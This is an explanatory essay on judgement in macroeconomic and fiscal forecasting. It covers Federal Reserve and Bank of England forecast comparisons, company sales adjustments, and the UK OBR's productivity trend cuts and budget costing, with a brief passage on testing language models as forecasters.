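Staff at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, prepare a forecast before each meeting of the committee that sets interest rates. For many years they published it, after a five-year delay, in the Greenbook. They use a large model as one input but decide the forecast by judgement, then put add factors into the model until it reproduces their figures. The archived model results therefore do not show what the model would have predicted on its own.

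In *Comparing Greenbook and Reduced Form Forecasts using a Large Realtime Dataset*, Faust and Wright tested 145 of these forecasts, from 1980 to 2000, against ten statistical methods that used the same versions of the data the staff had at the time. The simplest method took the latest value as the forecast, another was an autoregression on the last four quarters, and the most complex used dozens of series.

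Faust and Wright tested whether the staff were better at predicting the future or only at measuring the present. Official figures for the current quarter do not exist when forecasters start work, and some for the previous quarter may be missing too. The staff imitate the statistical agency's methods to estimate what it will report, and allow for one-off events such as hurricanes and dock strikes. To remove this advantage, Faust and Wright gave the statistical methods the staff's own estimate of the current quarter, as if it were data, and compared only the forecasts for later quarters. They then repeated the test, also giving the methods the staff's forecasts for up to three more quarters.

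Once the statistical methods were given the staff's estimate of the current quarter, the staff had no remaining advantage in forecasting output growth. No method clearly beat the simple autoregression, which in effect predicts that growth will return to its historical average at the usual speed. For inflation, the staff remained more accurate even when the methods were given the staff's forecasts for the next three quarters. Judgement was therefore useful for growth mainly in estimating the current quarter, while for inflation it added something that a large set of statistics did not. One possible reason for the inflation result is that the staff understood better than outsiders how their own institution would respond to rising prices.

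A newer model later proved as accurate as the Federal Reserve's staff, and in many cases more accurate. Edge, Kiley and Laforte (2009), in *A Comparison of Forecast Performance Between Federal Reserve Staff Forecasts*, examined more than 70 forecasts from 1996 onwards. They compared the staff's figures with those of the Federal Reserve's established model, statistical models and the newer one, a general equilibrium model that they had helped to build.

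Edge and colleagues are cautious about this comparison because they made the model's forecasts years later. They used only data available at each forecast date, but they had time to find errors in their code and knew from later research which kinds of model explained the period well. The staff had neither advantage. The test covers less than a decade and only one recession, so a model that happened to suit those years would look better than it is.

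### The Bank of England, 2000 to 2013

Fawcett, Körber and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating UK point and density forecasts from an estimated DSGE model*, compared three sets of forecasts. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee published the first set each quarter. The second came from COMPASS, the general equilibrium model that the Bank adopted in 2011. The third came from the Bank's statistical suite, which averages the results of many simple models, each estimated on only the latest seven years of data. Fawcett and colleagues re-estimated COMPASS and the suite for each quarter, using the data available at the time.

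Less than a year ahead, the committee's central forecasts were the most accurate for both growth and inflation. Further ahead, COMPASS was best on inflation and the statistical suite was best on growth. Fawcett and colleagues note that research on US forecasts found a similar pattern, with structural models becoming more accurate than Federal Reserve staff at about three quarters ahead. In Sweden, however, the central bank's policy committee tended to beat the bank's models.

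Few of the differences at the Bank were statistically significant, but a test on so short a sample could easily miss a useful improvement in accuracy. The usual test, which Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed in 1995, subtracts one forecaster's squared error from the other's in each period and divides the average difference by its standard error. A result above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. If two methods had typical errors of 1.1 and 1.0 points, and their errors had a correlation of 0.8 because the same shocks affected both, 50 independent forecasts would typically give a result of about 1.1. It would take more than 160 forecasts, or about 40 years of quarterly figures, to reach 2. The Bank's sample covered 53 quarters, and forecasts made for overlapping periods are not independent.

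The comparison also did not fully separate judgement from models. Fawcett and colleagues gave both models the Bank staff's estimates for the latest quarter, which partly reflect judgement. The committee had about a month more data than the models. The Bank introduced the two sets of models in 2005 and 2011, so economists designed them knowing what had happened in part of the period.

All three methods did badly after the financial crisis, forecasting too quick a recovery in growth. The committee had expected stronger world growth, easier credit, and lower import and energy costs than there were. COMPASS did worst on growth. It could not take in fast-moving news, and it assumed that productivity would keep growing at its pre-crisis rate. Letting the model's productivity trend change over time helped only a little.

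Adding a survey of outside forecasters' growth expectations to COMPASS helped much more, making its growth forecasts after the crisis about as good as the committee's at every horizon. The committee's advantage over the original model thus came largely from information that outside forecasters also had. This suggests that judgement can improve a model's forecasts without a committee adjusting them by hand, as long as the model can take that judgement as an input.

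Accuracy also depends on how a model uses outside information. When Fawcett and colleagues fixed COMPASS's interest rates at the path financial markets expected, its inflation forecasts became more accurate at almost all horizons if the model treated the path as news about the economy. They became less accurate if it treated the path as news about policy alone.

The British and American comparisons since 1999 support Fildes and Stekler's conclusion that adjustment makes forecasts more accurate over the next few quarters, but not two years ahead.

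### Judgements about uncertainty

A density forecast requires judgements about the range of possible outcomes as well as the most likely one. The Bank's committee chooses the centre of the range, its width, and its skew, which is how much greater the risks are on one side than the other. A committee that expects growth of 1.5 per cent but thinks a slump more likely than a boom will skew the range downwards.

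One way to check such a forecast is to calculate the probability it gave to the actual outturn or anything lower. For example, UK inflation was 3.5 per cent in the first quarter of 2012, and the committee's February 2012 forecast had given a 60 per cent chance of that figure or less. If the ranges are right, these probabilities should be spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent over many forecasts. Clustering at the two ends means the ranges are too narrow, and clustering in the middle means they are too wide. Fawcett and colleagues found that the committee's ranges for inflation one quarter ahead were too wide, while the models' ranges at short horizons were too narrow. At one and two years ahead, every method failed a formal version of this check, probably because the centres of the ranges were wrong.

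They also scored each method by the logarithm of the probability it had given to the outturn. On this score the committee was best one quarter ahead, but the statistical suite was significantly better than every other method on inflation one year ahead. The suite did very badly on growth at longer horizons because it had given very low probabilities to some outturns during the financial crisis, which lowers the score sharply. An outturn given a probability of 1 in 1,000 scores 4.6 points lower than one given 1 in 10.

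Galvão, Garratt and Mitchell (2021), in *Does judgment improve macroeconomic density forecasts?*, tested three kinds of judgement separately. They defined judgement as the difference between professional forecasters' probabilities for UK growth and inflation and those from statistical models. They then adjusted the models' probabilities to match the forecasters' mean, variance or skew, using entropic tilting, and measured whether accuracy improved.

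Judgements about the mean tended to help at short horizons and in times of unusual uncertainty. Judgements about the variance reduced accuracy at short horizons, though at longer ones they could improve estimates of the chance of an extreme outcome. Judgements about skew generally made the forecasts worse, except for growth at longer horizons after the recession of 2008–09, when the statistical models were slow to reflect the lower risk of another slump. Overall, the models' density forecasts were hard to improve on.

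Forecasters are worst at judging skew, which is unsurprising because they get so little feedback on it. A forecaster who estimates the chance of a slump at 15 per cent when it is really 10 per cent will need about 140 independent forecasts to detect the mistake. An error in the mean shows up much sooner. The results for variance agree with those from the European Central Bank's survey, at least outside the pandemic.

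### Sixty thousand company forecasts

Companies forecast the sales of thousands of products and learn the outcomes within weeks, so researchers can use their records to answer questions they cannot answer with economic forecasts. For *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four British-based companies: a food manufacturer, a pharmaceutical company, a maker of cleaning products and a retailer. Software produced each forecast, and staff then decided whether to change it. On average the companies adjusted 75 per cent of their forecasts, and the food manufacturer adjusted 91 per cent.

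Outside the retailer, adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. Large adjustments helped most, while small ones achieved little and often made forecasts less accurate. Fildes and Goodwin attribute this to the fact that a large change takes nerve, so people usually make one only if they have a strong reason, such as a planned sales promotion. Many of the small changes seemed to be made mainly to show that someone had looked at the forecast. A consultant told them that people in review meetings tended to adjust the forecasts for products that came up early and, as they tired, to approve later ones unchanged.

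The direction of an adjustment mattered even more. More than a third of upward adjustments outside the retailer should have been downward. If the companies had allowed only downward adjustments, the improvement would have been over 20 points instead of 3.6. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, especially about promotions. The average percentage error somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because forecasting sales of 150 when the outturn is 50 counts as an error of 200 per cent, while forecasting 50 when the outturn is 150 counts as 67 per cent. But Fildes and Goodwin found the same pattern in the median percentage error, which extreme cases distort less. The peer-reviewed version, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009) by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, confirms that accuracy rose in three of the four companies and that upward adjustments were much less likely to help.

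Staff at the retailer called their figures forecasts, but they were estimating how much stock to hold so that shops would rarely run out. Accuracy was therefore the wrong test of their upward adjustments, which appeared to double the error, from 32 to 65 per cent. McNees raises the possibility that economic forecasters, too, sometimes have aims other than accuracy.

The companies' experience supports one of McNees's conclusions, that many adjustments were unnecessary or excessive. The CPB's experts adjusted upwards more often than not, and this made their forecasts more accurate because the model they were correcting was biased, so the companies' experience does not show that economic forecasters should distrust upward adjustments in particular. The rule about size is also hard to apply to economic forecasts. A company's large adjustment usually reflects an event its own managers have planned,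 whereas a central bank's largest adjustments come in a crisis, when nobody has seen anything similar and the forecaster's information may be poor.

### Language models

Researchers have begun to test large language models as economic forecasters, but tests on past data can mislead because the models may have already read about the outcomes. A model trained on text up to 2025 may have read what inflation was in 2022, so its forecast for that year could be partly recall. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) cites evidence that such memorisation occurs in economic forecasting, and that hiding details in the question or telling the model to ignore later information does not remove it. The paper's own test asks the model whether it recalls the direction of the outcome, then checks whether its forecasts have more predictive power where recall is more likely. *Fake Date Tests* (2026)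 looks for the same problem by changing the wording and the date in the request. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, over the months that only the newer model's training covered. Other researchers avoid the problem by training models only on text written before a given date. The alternative is to record forecasts before the outturns exist, as economists do when they judge human forecasters, which means waiting just as long for the results.

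## Judging a long-run trend: UK productivity

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Its trend is how fast it would grow without booms, slumps and other temporary disturbances, and this largely determines how fast the OBR expects the economy to grow by the end of a five-year forecast. The OBR's committee chooses the trend itself, so there is no separate model forecast to compare it with. For most of the years since 2010, the committee chose a figure that turned out to be too high.

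### Why the trend is a matter of judgement

Statisticians can measure output and, less reliably, hours worked, but nobody can measure the trend in productivity. Measured UK productivity jumped during the pandemic, partly because lockdowns closed low-productivity industries, and fell back when they reopened. The jump therefore did not help to predict productivity over the next five years.

Forecasters also have few past changes of trend to learn from, because the past two and a half centuries contain only a handful of distinct eras of productivity growth. The OBR noted in March 2026 that growth averaged close to zero at the end of the 18th century and almost 4 per cent a year in the decades after the Second World War. It says such eras are easier to identify afterwards than while the economy is in them.

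Some simple arithmetic shows how long a change can take to become clear. If annual growth varies around its trend with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the average over n years has a standard error of 1/√n. By the usual test of two standard errors, a change of d points in the trend becomes clear after (2/d)² years, even to someone who knew the old trend exactly:

| Change in trend growth | Years needed to detect it |
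|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 2 |
| 0.5 points | 16 |
| 0.3 points | 44 |

UK productivity growth fell from an average of 2.1 per cent a year in 1998–2007 to 0.6 per cent in 2010–19. A fall of 1.5 percentage points should have shown up within about two years, and it did, but it was hard to know whether it would last. The OBR observes that sudden rises and falls in productivity are typically followed by some return to the earlier path, so a forecaster in 2010 had good reason to expect a recovery. No statistical test on two or three years of data could have distinguished a long slump from a lasting fall in trend growth.

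### A long average or a recent one

Someone who has to choose a trend usually starts from an average of past growth, and the answer depends heavily on which years go into it. The table uses the averages that the OBR published in November 2025, including 0.4 per cent a year for 2020–24:

| Years averaged | Growth a year | Rise in productivity over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1998–2007 | 2.1% | 11.0% |
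| Halfway between 1998–2007 and 2010–19 | 1.35% | 6.9% |
| 1998–2024, leaving out 2008 and 2009 | 1.2% | 5.9% |
| 2010–24 | 0.5% | 2.7% |
| 2020–24 | 0.4% | 2.0% |

A long average is precise, but it may include years when the economy behaved differently. A recent average avoids that problem but rests on few observations, and the years since 2020 include a pandemic and an energy crisis. With the same one-point standard deviation, a five-year average has a standard error of 0.45 points, about as large as the average.

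For some years the OBR assumed that the part of productivity growth not explained by investment would settle halfway between its averages before and after the financial crisis. A forecaster should choose the halfway figure if they see equal chances that growth will return to its pre-crisis average or stay at its post-crisis one. The OBR does not calculate its forecasts this way, but by the same reasoning a forecast of 2 per cent growth implies 93 per cent confidence in a return to the pre-crisis average, and a forecast of 1 per cent implies 27 per cent.

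### The recoveries that did not come

In his November 2017 Budget speech, quoted in *Experts strike back* from CIPD, the professional body for personnel managers, the then Chancellor Philip Hammond said that the OBR had forecast a recovery in productivity growth to about 2 per cent a year at 16 Budgets and other fiscal statements in a row. The BBC's *UK productivity growth to remain sluggish, says OBR* reports that the OBR's October 2017 review of its own forecasts found growth of only 0.2 per cent a year over the previous five years. Anyone who had expected 2 per cent a year would have overestimated the level of productivity at the end of that period by about 9 per cent.

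The OBR responded to the weak figures with several substantial downgrades after 2010. But a forecaster can lower the starting level of productivity and still expect growth to speed up from there, so each new forecast begins lower and climbs just as steeply. Castle and colleagues show that the OBR's forecasts were persistently above actual productivity, as if it expected growth to return to its pre-crisis rate.

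Castle and colleagues blame the OBR's model because, like other large models, it pulls forecasts back towards the old average after a structural break. But the OBR describes the medium-term trend as a judgement, so better equations would have helped only if the committee had also changed its judgement.

In November 2017 the OBR revised trend productivity growth down, so that it reached only 1.2 per cent a year at the end of the forecast (OBR, 2018). The cut helped to reduce forecast GDP growth over the next five years from 7.5 per cent to 5.7 per cent. By the start of 2022, productivity would be 4.6 per cent lower than in the spring Budget forecast, according to the Guardian's *The new projection for productivity growth is 4.6% lower* (2017).

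The OBR now puts the 2017 cut in medium-term productivity growth at 0.5 percentage points, while other accounts put it at 0.6. Rounding alone can produce this difference. For example, a cut from 1.76 to 1.24 per cent is 0.5 points, but the rounded rates of 1.8 and 1.2 differ by 0.6. The OBR also changed its measure of productivity in 2022, from output excluding oil and gas to the whole of GDP, so comparisons with older forecasts are inexact. Neither figure explains the full 4.6 per cent reduction in the forecast level of productivity. Growth half a point slower for nearly five years lowers the level by only about 2.4 per cent, so the rest must have come from a lower starting point and larger cuts in the early years.

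Even then, the OBR did not abandon the old trend. Its 2018 long-term projections assumed that productivity growth would rise after the five-year forecast period and reach 2.0 per cent a year from 2030–31 onwards.

By March 2025, the OBR had lowered its medium-term assumption for trend productivity growth from around 2.2 per cent to 1¼ per cent over ten years, according to its *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity* (2025). Its central forecast still had trend growth rising from 0.3 per cent in 2024 to about 1.3 per cent in 2029.

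### The cut of November 2025

The OBR reviewed the assumption over the summer of 2025 and cut it to 1.0 per cent. It set out its approach in the OBR's *Forecasting productivity* (2025), its ninth briefing paper, which it published with the November Budget. The calculation has two parts:

trend productivity growth = growth in total factor productivity + contribution of capital deepening

Capital deepening means each worker has more equipment, buildings and software to work with. Total factor productivity is the efficiency with which the economy combines labour and capital. Economists calculate its growth as the output growth left over after accounting for both, so any error in measuring output, hours or capital ends up in it. The OBR left capital deepening at 0.2 points and made the whole cut to total factor productivity growth, the hardest part to measure, which it lowered from 1.1 per cent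 to 0.8.

Its first reason was new data. Earlier data suggested that productivity growth after the pandemic was rising towards the old assumption. Later data showed output per hour falling by an average of 0.5 per cent a year between the second quarters of 2023 and 2025. That figure relies on the troubled Labour Force Survey. An alternative estimate, based on payroll, self-employment and other records, showed positive growth, though no stronger than in 2010–19. The OBR reasoned that any rapid rebound from the pandemic and the energy crisis would already have begun, so continued weakness was more likely to have lasting causes.

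It listed several such causes:

- Trade grew quickly as a share of GDP before the financial crisis, which probably raised productivity. The OBR expects the share to fall because of protectionism and Brexit.
- Finance, manufacturing and information technology contribute less to growth than they did before the mid-2000s, and the OBR does not expect that to reverse.
- An ageing population moves more workers into health and social care, where output per hour is relatively low.
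- The number of people entering higher education is growing more slowly.
- Climate change and the near-term cost of the move to net zero emissions also reduce growth.

The OBR set three influences against these. It judged that part of the recent weakness was temporary and would fade, that planning reforms would help, and that artificial intelligence would add 0.2 percentage points to annual growth by the fifth year. It expected AI to help less over that period than information technology had before 2008. Past averages are of little use in estimating AI's effect, because the OBR has no earlier period of AI adoption to measure. The effect could well be larger than 0.2 points.

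Without the gain from AI, trend growth in 2030 would be 0.8 per cent, still above the 2010–19 average. The new forecast therefore assumed a recovery, though a smaller one. Moore's *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast* gives a path that rises slowly from 0.7 per cent in 2026 to 1.0 per cent in 2030. The OBR's new figure was at the top of the range of forecasts, close to those of the Bank of England, the IMF and the National Institute of Economic and Social Research, among others.

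### The dispute over timing

The OBR told the Treasury the outcome of its review on 7 August 2025 but did not publish it until 26 November. In the meantime, economists argued in public about whether it should cut the forecast at all.

*Navigating in the fog*, a paper by the left-leaning Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), called a downgrade "premature" because the latest firm data were in line with the OBR's expectations, the Bank of England expected a stronger recovery and new government policies might raise growth. It also warned that a downgrade would trigger damaging fiscal tightening without watertight evidence to justify it.

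Pantheon Macroeconomics, a consultancy, thought only a small downgrade was needed and expected the OBR to cut potential GDP growth by 0.1 percentage points a year, a third of the eventual cut. It relied on payroll records from the tax authority, which showed annual productivity growth of 2.1 per cent in the second quarter of 2025, according to City AM's *OBR risks being ‘unreasonably pessimistic’ as Reeves set to be given leeway*. The official survey-based estimate for the same quarter was a fall of 0.8 per cent on a year earlier. Pantheon thought it too pessimistic to assume that productivity would stay almost stagnant for ever. The OBR did not assume this, as its new trend growth rate was about double the average since 2010.

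In *Trend setters*, a report from the Resolution Foundation, another think tank, Thwaites and Christensen (2025) pointed to the awkward timing of the OBR's change. The OBR had kept its judgement much the same for eight years, then changed it when the most recent data were, if anything, a little better.

The strongest reason for cutting the forecast was that the OBR's errors had gone the same way for fifteen years. With that record, the OBR should not have needed another weak quarter before making the cut, or delayed it because of one better quarter. Because the change was only 0.3 points, waiting for clear evidence would have meant waiting for decades. Two months after the cut, Castle and colleagues criticised the OBR for having ignored the shift in trend for many years.

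IPPR's warning about fiscal tightening was a different kind of argument, because the cost of a tax rise is not evidence of how fast productivity will grow. That cost might justify looser fiscal rules, or a government waiting before it acts on an uncertain number. But a forecaster who allowed for it would be choosing the forecast for its consequences, which is a source of bias in official forecasts generally.

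The OBR estimated that slower productivity growth on its own could have reduced tax receipts by about £16 billion in 2029–30, more than the £10 billion margin the government had in March against its main target for that year. But the OBR also expected higher inflation and wages, and a larger share of national income going to wages and consumption, which the government taxes more heavily than profits and investment. These changes more than made up the loss, and the receipts forecast before any new policy was £16 billion higher than in March.

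Higher spending then outweighed the extra receipts, and the November Budget raised taxes by £26 billion a year by 2029–30. The government used part of that to pay for £11 billion of new spending and part to increase its margin. The cut to the productivity forecast made the Budget harder but does not by itself explain the tax rise.

The choice of trend still mattered more than these offsetting changes suggest. The OBR calculated that the government would have missed the target by £6 billion if productivity grew by 0.5 per cent a year, and met it by a margin of £59 billion if growth rose to 1.5 per cent.

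### New forecasts and new data in 2026

The OBR kept its central judgement in both of its 2026 forecasts. In March it left total factor productivity growth at 0.8 per cent and raised the contribution of capital deepening slightly, to about 0.3 percentage points, because it expected more investment. In October it cut trend productivity growth in 2027 to 0.7 per cent, mainly because of higher energy prices, and forecast a rise to 1.1 per cent in 2031.

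| Forecast | Total factor productivity growth | Trend productivity growth in the final year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 1.1% | 1.3% (2029) |
| November 2025 | 0.8% | 1.0% (2030) |
| March 2026 | 0.8% | 1.0% (2030) |
| October 2026 | 0.8% | 1.1% (2031) |

The assumed gain from AI also stayed at 0.2 points in October. By September 2026, 30 per cent of UK businesses reported using some form of AI, twice the share of two years earlier. Output per worker in information and communication grew at an annual rate of 7.6 per cent between late 2024 and mid-2026, up from 1.3 per cent in 2022–24. In professional, scientific and technical services it grew by 3.7 per cent, after falling by 0.8 per cent a year. These changes are consistent with an early effect of AI. But growth in hotels and restaurants, where the OBR thinks AI has had less effect so far, recovered by even more, from −3.3 to 3.2 per cent,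 while output per worker in administrative and support services began to fall. The data are volatile and cover only seven quarters, so they cannot separate the effect of AI from other causes.

The ONS made a larger change in September 2026, after the OBR had closed its forecast, when it published a new method of estimating hours worked, which it has since adopted for its headline measure of productivity. The old method took average hours directly from the Labour Force Survey and implied that for several years full-time employees took less holiday than the legal minimum. The new method combines more sources and assumes that workers take all the leave they are entitled to. The OBR calls this a strong assumption, and the ONS is still investigating it.

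| Average annual growth, 2010–24 | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Average hours per worker | 0.2% | −0.3% |
| Output per worker | 0.6% | 0.7% |

Growth in output per worker is roughly growth in output per hour plus growth in average hours. The new method raises growth in output per hour by 0.6 percentage points a year and lowers growth in average hours by almost as much, so output per worker hardly changes. Workers produced about as much as the ONS had thought, but in fewer hours.

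The revised figures make the OBR's past productivity forecasts look less over-optimistic in some years, though growth of 1.0 per cent a year is still only half what the OBR had assumed before 2017. The slowdown also looks less peculiar to Britain, because the revisions bring UK growth in the decade after the crisis closer to that of other large rich economies.

IPPR was right that the evidence available in 2025 was weak, since the ONS replaced the series within a year. That does not show the cut was a mistake, because wages and tax receipts depend on output per worker. If the OBR raises its forecast of output per hour to match the new data, it will also have to consider lowering its forecast of average hours. The OBR has said it will consider the new measure for its next forecast.

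### Would a mechanical rule have done better?

Castle and colleagues compared the OBR's forecasts with their own smoothed robust forecast, which extends the average growth of the previous two years and requires no judgement about the future. They applied this rule at each OBR forecast date, using the data available at the time, and checked both sets of forecasts against later figures.

For forecasts made and checked between 2010 and early 2020, the rule was much more accurate than the OBR beyond about five quarters ahead. When the test is extended to the third quarter of 2025, the two are similarly accurate up to about ten quarters ahead, after which the rule's advantage grows with the horizon. The pattern has been similar since the OBR changed its definition in 2022, but those 13 quarters are too few to test a five-year forecast. The whole sample contains only three separate five-year periods.

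The test period also favoured the rule. Growth fell before the test began and then stayed low, so a method that extrapolated recent growth was bound to beat one that expected a recovery. The rule would take two years to reflect a recovery fully. If trend growth rose from 0.5 to 1.5 per cent a year, the two-year average would be 1.0 per cent after one year and 1.5 per cent after two.

The rule would also be noisy. If quarterly growth varies independently around its trend with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, as in the earlier example of this method, these are the typical errors in a forecast of the level of productivity five years ahead:

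| Forecast growth a year | Trend stays at 0.5% | Trend has just risen to 1.5% | Trend rose to 1.5% two years ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of last two years | 4.2% | 6.5% | 4.2% |
| Always 1.0% | 3.4% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Always 2.0% | 7.8% | 3.4% | 3.4% |

The rule is much more accurate than a forecaster who insists on 2 per cent while the economy is growing by 0.5. It is no better than one who chooses 1 per cent, whichever way the economy goes, because the noise in a two-year average adds more error than being wrong by half a point a year. On these assumptions, a fixed judgement is less accurate than the rule only when it is wrong by more than about 0.7 points. The OBR's assumption of about 2 per cent was further out than that, on both the old data and the new. Its present assumption would be less accurate than the rule only if the trend were below about 0.3 per cent or above 1.7. Averaging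 over five years instead of two would cut the rule's typical error to 3.2 per cent, but the rule would then take five years to absorb a change.

A recent example shows how noise in the data can affect the rule's forecast. In mid-2025 the survey-based figures showed productivity falling by 0.5 per cent a year over the previous two years, so the rule would have forecast a further fall of about 2.5 per cent over the next five years. The OBR had the same figures but judged that the survey was misleading, and forecast a rise of about 4 per cent between 2025 and 2030. Nobody can check that forecast yet, but few economists would have defended a forecast of continued decline.

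The opposite mistake is also possible. The ONS (2026) reports that its survey-based and payroll-based measures have sometimes shown different trends, especially recently. *The boom in the denominator*, from the Productivity Institute, a UK research body, casts doubt on whether the latest improvement in measured productivity is a true revival, because hours worked stopped growing while output grew more slowly than in the late 2010s. If employers have simply stopped hiring, productivity may rise once and then level off, and the rule would extend that single rise over five years.

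Castle and colleagues judged both methods against figures that predate the new ONS data. Adding 0.6 points a year to measured growth raises the level of productivity after five years by about 3 per cent, which moves the outturns closer to the OBR's forecasts and further from a rule that extrapolated the old, lower growth rates. The rule's advantage would probably shrink, though the OBR's errors from the early 2010s would remain large because it was expecting growth of about 2 per cent. Even so, the comparison would have been a useful warning, because by 2012 or 2013 it would have shown the OBR's forecasts well above recent growth. The committee would then have had to explain at every Budget why it still expected a recovery.

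## From the economic forecast to the budget forecast

Productivity growth affects a Budget mainly through tax receipts. To estimate the effect, forecasters work through the taxes and spending programmes one by one, and each requires judgements that are not in the economic forecast.

### Receipts

For any one tax, the basic calculation is

receipts = tax base × effective rate

The tax base is whatever the government taxes, such as wages, profits or consumer spending, and the effective rate is the share of it that the government collects. The economic forecast gives the growth of the base, but the effective rate also changes.

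Income tax shows why. The OBR's *Income tax* describes a model for tax on employees' pay that starts from last year's receipts, then applies an average tax rate to growth in employment and a marginal rate to growth in earnings. Suppose every worker earns £30,000 and pays nothing on the first £12,500 and 20 per cent on the rest, or £3,500 in tax. If employment rises by 1 per cent, so do receipts. If pay rises by 1 per cent instead, each worker pays 20 per cent of an extra £300, and receipts rise by 1.7 per cent. They would rise by only 1 per cent if the government also raised the tax-free allowance by 1 per cent, but the UK has frozen most of its thresholds until April 2031. The OBR estimates that an extra percentage point on earnings and prices raises receipts from income tax and National Insurance, a payroll tax, by £7 billion a year. That is about £2.5 billion more than if thresholds rose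 with inflation.

The elasticity of receipts is the percentage by which they rise when nominal GDP, the money value of output, rises by 1 per cent. Frozen thresholds push it above 1. Fuel duty, a fixed number of pence per litre, pulls it down, because inflation does not raise it. Suppose that the elasticity for all receipts together is 1.1, that the forecast is £1,000 billion and that nominal GDP grows by 3.5 percentage points more than expected. The extra revenue is

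£1,000 billion × 1.1 × 3.5% = £38.5 billion

An elasticity of 1.1 is consistent with the OBR's figures. In October 2026 it calculated that nominal growth 0.1 points a year lower from 2027-28 would worsen the current budget by £5 billion in 2029-30. Nominal GDP would be 0.3 per cent lower by then, and 1.1 × 0.3 per cent of the £1,513 billion of forecast receipts is £5 billion. Growth 0.3 points a year lower would use up the government's £15 billion margin.

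In a single year the rule can be badly wrong, because the composition of growth can matter as much as its rate. Nominal GDP grew by 5.5 per cent in 2024-25, 3.6 points more than the OBR had forecast in March 2024. On receipts of £1,139 billion the rule implies a gain of about £45 billion, but the OBR attributes only £20 billion of extra receipts to the economy. Earnings grew 2.5 points faster than forecast, which, together with higher employment, brought in £13 billion more income tax and National Insurance. But households saved much of their extra income, and VAT came in £2 billion below forecast.

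Effective rates also change when statisticians revise the base. Since March 2024 the ONS has raised its estimates of nominal GDP in earlier years, but the tax collected in those years has not changed, so the economy had been producing less tax per pound of output than the OBR thought when it made its forecast. As a result, receipts in 2024-25 matched the forecast in pounds but were 38.8 per cent of GDP, rather than the 40.9 per cent the OBR had expected.

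### What recent receipts mean

Forecasters next compare the model's forecast with actual receipts. If receipts are higher, they have to decide how much of the excess will recur. The table shows how the OBR revised its forecast of income tax and National Insurance between March and October 2026. The figures exclude tax that people pay through annual returns.

| Reason for the change (£ billion) | 2026-27 | 2030-31 |
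|---|---|---|
| Higher forecast of earnings | +2.3 | +8.6 |
| Receipts so far this year | +4.1 | +4.2 |
| Number of employees | +1.0 | −2.9 |
| Other | +2.0 | +1.8 |
| New policy, including indirect effects | 0.0 | −5.1 |
| Total | +9.4 | +6.6 |

The OBR carried the whole of this year's £4.1 billion surplus forward to every later year. But it thinks public sector workers may have received their pay rises earlier than usual in 2026, which would have brought some of the tax forward. If this explains any of the surplus, the adjustment is too large.

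Capital gains tax is even harder to forecast, because people choose when to sell their assets. Receipts in 2025-26, mostly from sales in the previous tax year, were 78 per cent higher than a year earlier. Some owners had sold early because they expected the October 2024 Budget to raise the tax. The more sales they had brought forward from future years, the lower future receipts would be. In March 2026 the OBR judged from people's behaviour before earlier tax changes that sales worth £4.3 billion in tax had been brought forward, £3.2 billion of it from later years. The tax authority then studied the pattern of sales through the year and found that £5.8 billion had been brought forward, but only £1.5 billion of it from later years, because sales in the rest of 2024-25 were weak.

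Mainly for this reason, the OBR raised its forecast for 2026-27 by almost £5 billion. An earlier judgement about the same tax had erred in the other direction. The OBR had assumed that the unusually large gains of 2020-21 and 2021-22 would unwind over one year, but they took longer. Over its last ten forecasts, the OBR's average error a year ahead was 24.5 per cent for capital gains tax and 4.3 per cent for total receipts.

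### Spending

Departmental budgets make up almost half of public spending. The government sets them in cash, so the OBR takes them as given and judges only how much departments will underspend. For most welfare benefits, it multiplies the expected number of claimants by the average payment, which rises each April in line with the previous September's inflation rate. Debt interest depends on the amount of debt, interest rates and, because a large share of UK government bonds are index-linked, inflation.

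The number of claimants can be as uncertain as any tax base. Claims for health and disability benefits have risen sharply since the pandemic, and the OBR assumes that they will keep rising, but more slowly. If they continued to rise at the post-pandemic pace, spending in 2031-32 would be about £25 billion higher than forecast. A return to the pre-pandemic pace would make it £13 billion lower. Here too the forecaster must judge from only a few years of evidence whether a recent change will last.

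### Costing a new policy

Forecasters add the effect of newly announced measures last. For a change in a tax rate, they multiply the tax base by the change and then estimate how people will respond, which is harder. In October 2026 the government added two percentage points to the tax rates on savings income. The OBR expects this to raise £0.6 billion a year. It would raise about £0.2 billion more, but the OBR expects savers to move money into tax-free accounts and similar products, which removes about a quarter of the initial yield.

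Forecasters can base such an estimate on what savers did before, but they have much less evidence about a group that has never paid the tax. From January 2029, foreign governments' investment funds will lose part of their exemption from UK tax. The OBR expects this to raise £0.7 billion in 2029-30. No administrative data exist on what these funds own or would owe, and the funds can restructure their holdings to avoid the tax. The OBR reduced the estimate heavily to allow for this and rated it highly uncertain, along with six other costings in the same Budget.

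Measures against unpaid tax raise a similar difficulty. The OBR lowers the departments' estimates to allow for taxpayers who find new ways round the rules and for over-optimism about hiring and training inspectors. According to the OBR's *Forecasting the public finances* (2011), most of its tax forecasts at the time held non-compliance at a constant share of revenue. Governments have announced around 65 compliance measures since the start of 2024. Each costing may be reasonable by itself, but the total relies on the October 2026 forecast's assumption of a sustained fall in the share of tax that goes unpaid, and that share has been broadly flat in recent years.

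A costing can also be wrong because the government does not carry out the policy as planned. In 2023 the OBR judged that extending a talking-therapy programme would raise employment by 10,000, but the extension did not happen. It expected Connect to Work, a scheme for people with health conditions, to add about 25,000 workers, but the scheme now looks likely to help a third fewer people than planned by 2028-29. The effect of a popular policy can also be hard to judge. More parents than expected have taken up free childcare, which has raised its cost, but some of them might have worked similar hours without it.

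### The fiscal multiplier

A large package of measures also changes the economy on which the forecast rests. A fiscal multiplier is the change in output for each pound of extra spending or lower tax. The OBR counts only the effect through demand, and estimates separately any effect on potential output. It starts from these figures, which it takes from published research:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
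|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax changes | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0 |
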